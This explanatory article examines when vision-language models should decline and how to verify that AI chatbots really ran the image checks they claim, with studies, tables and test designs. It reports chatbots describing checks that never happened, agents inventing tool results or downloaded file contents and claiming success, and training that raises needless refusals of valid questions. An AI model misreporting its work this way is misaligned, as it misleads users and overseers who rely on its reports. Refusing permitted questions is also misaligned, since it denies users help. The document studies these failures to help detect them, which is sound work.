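A model should sometimes decline to answer. A reward can encourage this by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −4 for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected score than declining only when the model has more than an 80% chance of being right. If a wrong answer also scored 0, guessing would never score lower than declining, so the reward would not encourage the model to decline when it is uncertain.

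Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, used supervised examples to teach models to decline to answer when the picture doesn't support the question. They first trained the component that passes image information to the language model, so that it linked each question more closely to the correct picture. They then showed the model 3,000 questions, each with four different pictures: the correct one, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind (such as another chest X-ray) and an unrelated one. The model learned to answer when shown the correct picture and to decline when shown any of the other three.

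Ten models were trained with this method, some more than once, for 15 training runs in all. Before training, the models gave unsupported answers to between 45.0% and 88.2% of questions with blank or wrong pictures. Afterwards, they did so for 2.9% to 18.1%.

But the models also refused more questions they should have answered. In four runs with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, needless refusals averaged 14.8%, up from 2.6%, and ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%. In one run with InternVL3-8B, needless refusals reached 44.3%, and accuracy on valid pictures fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. Runs of the same model differed only in their random starting point, so a developer should test each trained model before releasing it.

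Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often users send the wrong picture. Suppose 50 of 1,000 requests come with a blank or wrong picture. At the average rates for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training would reduce unsupported answers from about 23 to 5 but increase needless refusals from about 25 to 141. That might suit a hospital, but most chatbot users would find it very annoying. Developers can adjust the balance after training by making the model less likely to start a refusal. In one run, this reduced needless refusals from 29.2% to 10.0%, while about one in ten answers to blank or wrong pictures remained unsupported.

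Prompting was a worse option. Telling an untrained model to decline questions the image didn't support reduced unsupported answers to 7.0%, but the model then refused 38.0% of valid questions.

A model seems to need training examples of the particular situation in which it should decline to answer. In a smaller test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave unsupported answers to 44.7% of questions with blank or wrong pictures before training. Training only on questions with the correct picture raised this rate to 96.4%, presumably because the model never saw an example of declining. Adding refusals of unanswerable questions about correct pictures lowered it only to 77.3%, while training on all four kinds of picture lowered it to 6.1%.

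Image verification usually poses a different problem. The flood photo is the picture the user is asking about, but it doesn't contain the photographer's name or the date. A model trained to reject blank and mismatched pictures could still guess the name and date. It might also refuse too many questions about low-quality screenshots, because when Ahmed and colleagues blurred valid pictures, the trained model refused up to 63% of questions about them.

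A developer could adapt the method by changing the search results instead of the picture. The model would see the flood photo and the same question with four different search results. It would learn to date the photo from three news pages that carry it, to tell the user when the search finds no earlier copy, to reject pages about another flood, and to report an error message as a failed search. Nobody seems to have published a system trained this way.

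## How can anyone tell that the check was really made?

A user normally sees only a chatbot's final answer, which may describe checks that never happened. The most elaborate example in the Tow Center's photo test came from Copilot. It claimed to have checked the Myanmar earthquake photo's metadata, run searches on three engines, analyzed the shadows with a Bellingcat tool and searched US copyright records. Copilot concluded that "John Smith" had taken the photo at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow on 23 June 2025. The metadata claim was easy to disprove because the uploaded file contained no metadata.

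GPT-5's claim that a "thorough reverse search" had failed to find the Reuters photo from Gaza is harder to judge. According to CJR, GPT-5 sometimes gave correct links to pages with the picture it was asked about, so it seemed able to run such searches. In this case it may have run a poor search, searched for words instead of the image, or invented the search, and readers can't tell which from the wording of its answer.

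### How common are invented checks?

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) looked for answers that reported a tool's result although no tool had run. The 13 models, all fairly old, worked with simulated tools for tasks such as looking up the weather. The share of invented results ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes 3, an open model, with Gemini 2.0 Flash at 38.5%. These are minimum figures, because the rule for spotting invented results missed about a third of the cases that an AI judge flagged.

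The software around the models caused part of the problem. In 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model got no tool result, the model had written a tool request and a final answer in the same response. The software accepted the answer and never ran the request, so the user got the result the model expected. One Qwen model called tools in 61% of runs with this software but in 93.5% when it could use its own request format. A developer can prevent much of this by making the model wait for the result after each request.

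Newer models seem to do better, although the evidence comes from different tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports how often, during training, the model's final account of its work contradicted what it had done. On tasks that several Claude models shared, this happened in 0.18% of attempts, compared with 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6. The true rate is probably higher, because the classifier used to detect these contradictions flags only clear-cut cases. The figure also covers training tasks such as coding, so it doesn't measure how often Claude would claim to have run a reverse image search when it hadn't.

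### Was there a call?

The best evidence that a check took place is a trace from the application that ran the tool, not from the model's own text. In Gurram's failed runs, the model's text contained a tool request, so an auditor who counted requests would have recorded a check each time. Each request therefore needs a matching result from the tool.

A file the model produced isn't proof either. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave AI agents 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken or missing tools. In one example, an agent made up the contents of a file it was supposed to download, saved the fake and reported success.

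A model can really call a tool and still give it the wrong input. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a Qwen model that searched a factory database for faults at a station called "BOND-1". The query returned nothing because no such station existed, but the model reported that the bonding station had excellent quality. A trace that recorded only "database query: completed" would not have shown the mistake. In a later experiment, the model invented 43% of the identifiers across 72 calls.

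*CodeV* (2025) checked whether the crops made by two open models contained the object each question was about, and found that the models often reached the right answer without using the crop tool properly. A model checking a flood photo captioned "Porto, yesterday" might likewise crop it to a patch of brown water, search for that patch and find nothing. A useful record of the check therefore includes the exact image the model submitted, along with the search engine, the time and the full result.

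Gurram also measured how much damage a wrong request can do. After the model wrote its first request, software changed one detail, such as replacing London with Manchester. The altered call ran without an error on 277 tasks that the same model had got right without the change. With the change, the model got 186 of them (67%) wrong. The models could have noticed that the result was for the wrong city and called the tool again, but they rarely did.

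### Does the answer match the result?

If the trace contains a suitable call, the next step is to compare each claim in the answer with the trace. For the flood photo, the date, town and photographer in the answer should each appear on one of the three news pages, and the answer shouldn't mention any check that is missing from the trace. This comparison also catches results that the model misread.

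People who see only the answer are poor at spotting invented results, even when they agree with each other. In Gurram's study, three annotators were unanimous on 91 of 100 answers. For reference, they had only a description of each task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", and not the correct answer. In 18 cases, their majority verdict differed from that of a program that checked the traces. Recalculating what the tools should have returned supported the program in 16 of these cases and the annotators in none. In eight of the 18, the answer gave a plausible result although no tool had run.

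Automatic scoring has the same weakness. An answer could pass a simple text-matching test just by naming the right city. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% on 306 tasks under that test, but 5.6% when a program checked the traces from the same runs.

This comparison is hard to automate fully. Gurram tried a rule that blocked any answer containing a number that was not in the tools' results. Only 24% of the blocked tasks were ones the model got wrong without the rule, which was worse than blocking answers at random. This was partly because the rule counted list numbers and parts of dates as invented figures. A similar rule for image checks would need to handle cases where "three years ago" and a date on a news page mean the same thing.

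Comparing results with answers may matter more as models improve. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) analysed about 6,900 failures by 20 models on tasks with real tools. Stopping too early accounted for less than 4% of failures by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but they drew faulty conclusions from what they had retrieved in 20% and 25% of their failures, respectively. These are shares of failures, not of all tasks, so they don't show that such errors have become more common. They suggest that counting tool calls will miss many of the mistakes that strong models still make.

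An answer can also match the trace even though the tool's result didn't influence it. For example, a model may recognise the Italian flood from its training, run a search anyway and then cite the pages. The model's own explanation isn't enough to show whether the search affected its answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removed objects from pictures and measured how much the models' predictions changed. The models' explanations sometimes left out objects that had a large effect on the prediction and mentioned others that had little.

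### Did the result change the answer?

To find out whether a result governs the answer, a tester can change the result while keeping the picture and the question the same. A developer can do this without access to the model's internals if the developer's own application runs the search and passes the result back. For the flood photo, the test might look like this:

| What the search returns | Answer if the result governs | Warning sign |
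|---|---|---|
| Three news pages, the oldest from three years ago | The caption is false | The model still accepts the caption |
| One news page from yesterday that places the photo in Porto | The caption may be right, though some details suggest Italy | The model cites a three-year-old page that it never received |
| A completed search with no matches | No earlier copy found, caption unconfirmed | The model calls the photo new, or AI-generated |
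| An error message | The search failed | The model reports that the search found nothing |

Nobody seems to have published this experiment with reverse image search, but researchers have done it with cropping tools. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested six open models that can zoom in on part of a picture. They replaced each crop a model selected with a different part of the same picture. On one test of finding small details, this made almost no difference to the overall accuracy of two of the models. DeepEyes was right 83.3% of the time with the real crops and 83.8% with the wrong ones, and Thyme's accuracy fell by one point.

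Mini-o3's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 23.6%. That drop overstates how much it relied on the crops, because the model often detected that it had received the wrong part of the image and kept requesting crops until it ran out of calls. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, its accuracy was higher but still well below normal.

Wang and colleagues also measured the effect of single crops. Let *g* be the probability that the model gives to the right option minus the probability it gives to the strongest wrong one. They gave the model either the real crop or an unrelated one after exactly the same request, and calculated

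visual evidence gain = *g* (real crop) − *g* (unrelated crop).

For DeepEyes, *g* rose by an average of 0.41 after a real crop and 0.36 after an unrelated one, so nearly nine-tenths of the increase came from making a call, regardless of what it returned. A chatbot that behaved the same way would become more confident about a photo simply because it had run a search. For Qwen3-VL-8B, *g* rose by 0.20 after a real crop and almost zero after an unrelated one, so the content of the crop clearly mattered.

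With text, models usually follow a result that contradicts what they are likely to remember. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 models 750 questions on subjects such as finance and medicine, and set the tools to return surprising values. Grok 4.3, the best of them, ignored the result on 1.7% of the questions, although it skipped the tool on 11.8%. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller and older model, ignored the result on 30.4%. A reverse image search probably falls between these tests and the cropping tests, because a model can guess the place from the picture but rarely the photographer.

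Changing the tool's result to see whether the answer changes is an imperfect test too. If a model is already certain and right, an unchanged answer doesn't show that it would ignore a search when it was unsure. A model may also have good reason to reject a planted result, such as when the page names Porto but every shop sign is in Italian. It should then tell the user about the conflict. A model that never calls the tool will appear to resist every planted result. In an earlier version of Gurram's analysis, Gemini 2.0 Flash appeared to resist 95% of the altered requests, but it had hardly run any tools.

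Newsrooms can't change what a consumer chatbot's built-in search returns, but the results sometimes change anyway. In Full Fact's trial, the models changed their answers about the fake Ryanair picture after the fact check appeared, which was fairly good evidence that search results determined the later answers.

### Failures that look like results

Models report a failed check much more honestly when the tool returns an explicit failure message. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash questions that only a tool could answer, such as the balance of a fictional bank account. Every tool call returned something unusable. The researchers counted an answer as dishonest if it stated a value that the result couldn't support, or if it declined to answer and gave a false reason.

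| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| An error or a timeout | 0% |
| "OK", with the data cut off | 3.5% |
| "OK", with no data | 8.1% |
| "OK", without the field needed | 14.0% |
| "OK", with outdated data | 18.6% |
| "OK", with unreadable text | 23.3% |
| "OK", with the value blacked out | 45.3% |

A search engine that blocks a chatbot's request may return an empty page marked as a success, and the model could easily report this as "no earlier copies". The developer's software should turn such responses into plain error messages before the model receives them.

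A short instruction also cut the share of dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9%. Sethi and colleagues told the model to begin its answer with a line giving the retrieval status as "OK" or "FAILED", and listed what counted as a failure. When the model wrote "FAILED", the rest of its answer was honest more than 99% of the time. It made up a value in nearly half of the answers that lacked the line, so software could hold those answers back.

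Every tool call in this test failed, so we can't tell how often the model would write "FAILED" after a successful call. For image searches, the line would also need a third option, "completed, no match", because an empty result isn't always a failure.

### A test set for deferral

A test of whether a model defers when it should needs pictures that it can handle alone as well as pictures that it can't. Testers can sort them by letting the model answer each question several times without tools, as Cheng and colleagues did with text. The set also needs cases in which the right tool finds nothing or isn't available:

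| Case | Good response | Failure it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| A famous landmark | Names it directly | An unnecessary call |
| A published news photo, with the question "who took this?" | Searches with the image and links to a credited copy | An answer from memory |
| The same photo with a false caption | Searches and corrects the caption | Running only a watermark test |
| An unpublished phone photo | Reports that the search found no earlier copy | An invented source, or a claim that the photo is AI-generated |
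| An AI-made picture without a watermark | Reports that the test found no mark, and that this proves little | Calling the picture authentic |
| Any of these, without the suitable tool | Tells the user that it can't run the check | Describing the check anyway |
| Any of these, with a tool that returns an error | Reports that the check failed | Reporting that the check found nothing |

Each photo with a false caption should also appear with its true caption. Otherwise a model that rejects every caption would get a perfect score on this part of the test.

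The unpublished photos have to stay private, because a search engine may index them as soon as they are online. Testers should also save the search results from the first run and reuse them. Otherwise a model may do better the following week only because someone has published a fact check.

Cases where the model has no suitable tool need a separate scoring rule. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) tested models with requests that explicitly called for a tool when only an unsuitable one was available. It counted a direct answer as wrong, because the answer should have depended on a tool the model couldn't use. That rule suits a request like "run a reverse image search on this", but it is too strict for "is this real?", where a judgment by eye may still help if the model says that's what it is.

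### Scoring the test

Suppose the set contains 100 images that need a check and 100 that don't. The model checks 60 of the first group and 30 of the second:

| | Checked | Not checked | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a check | 60 | 40 | 40% underuse |
| Doesn't need a check | 30 | 70 | 30% overuse |
| All images | 90 | 110 | 35% mismatch |

The 35% mismatch is the 40 missed checks plus the 30 unnecessary ones, divided by 200. It depends on the mix of images, so it can mislead. If only 10% of users' images needed a check, the same model would have a mismatch of 31%, while a model that never checked anything would have a mismatch of 10%. Reporting underuse and overuse separately is better.

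Final accuracy would hide most of this. Suppose that when an image needs a check, a model is right 80% of the time if it runs one and follows the result, and 20% of the time otherwise. On the other images, it is right 98% of the time either way. Three models could then get the same score:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed checks made | 60 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
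| Results followed on these images | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Unnecessary checks | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Underuse | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| Overuse | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| Final accuracy | 77% | 77% | 77% |

Model A needs to search more often when it can't answer on its own. Model B already does, but it ignores 40 of the results, so searching more wouldn't help it. Model C skips as many needed checks as Model A but wastes none of the checks it makes.

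Soni found differences of this kind between models. GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen3.6-27B both used tools correctly on about 79% of the questions that required one. Qwen skipped the tool more often (19.9% against 14.2%), while GPT-5.4 Mini ignored the result more often (5.5% against 0.7%). On 250 questions that needed no tool, two larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, called one on 78% of them and none of them, respectively.

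A full evaluation of image checks would therefore score underuse, overuse, ignored results and invented checks separately. It could also score whether the model credited a detector suited to the kind of edit, as Li and colleagues did.

The test also needs enough images and repeated runs. If a model checks 60 of 100 images, its true rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 69%. Running the same images five times shows how often the model's choice varies, but it doesn't make those 100 images more typical of what users upload. Repetition matters most when testers alter the tool's result, because a model may change its answer by chance. If it accepts the Porto caption in eight of ten runs with the planted page and in one of ten with the real pages, the difference is unlikely to be chance.

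### What companies promise

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, includes two standards that cover false claims about checks. The model should assert only what it believes to be true, and it should not create false impressions by omission. Making up a metadata reading would break the first standard. Reporting "no watermark found" to a worried user, without mentioning that many AI-generated pictures have none, would arguably break the second. The summary also lists inventing inputs and disclaiming tool results among the faults that Anthropic's automated audit tracks.

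In the September card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. But it was also more willing than recent Claude models to state something it knew to be false when a developer told it to and the harm seemed small. If a developer tells the model to assure customers that "all images are verified", it might therefore say so whether or not a check has run. No company seems to have published a figure for false claims about image checks.

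### What users and newsrooms can ask for

For most users, the best evidence is a link to a page that contains the same picture. They should open the page, compare the pictures and look at the date, because a link can lead to a page about the right event that doesn't show the photo. This happened with Google Lens after the Huntingdon train attack.

When there is no page to link to, the user can ask for the exact wording of the tool's result. "SynthID: not detected" is more useful than "I checked for AI" because the user can look up what that test covers. Asking "did you really run the search?" is less useful because the model also generates that reply, which may be as unreliable as the first answer. Ideally, the application would display the tool's result next to the answer so that the user doesn't have to rely on the model's account.

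The answer should also name the checks the model didn't make. For an unpublished photo of a flooded street, it might read: "I ran one reverse image search and found no earlier copy, but that doesn't show the photo is new. I couldn't read the camera's metadata because you sent a screenshot, and I haven't compared the street with a map. The caption is unconfirmed."

A newsroom that pays for a verification tool can require the supplier to keep the trace of every answer, including the submitted image, the full result and any errors, and to let editors export it. The newsroom can then compare a random sample of answers with their traces.

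The sample has to be fairly large to catch rare made-up checks. If a share *p* of answers describes a check that never took place, a sample of *n* answers has a (1 − *p*)*ⁿ* chance of containing none of them. At 2%, a sample of 50 would miss the problem 36% of the time, and a sample of 150 about 5% of the time. Software can easily search every trace for answers that mention a search when none ran, so the editors can focus on misread results.
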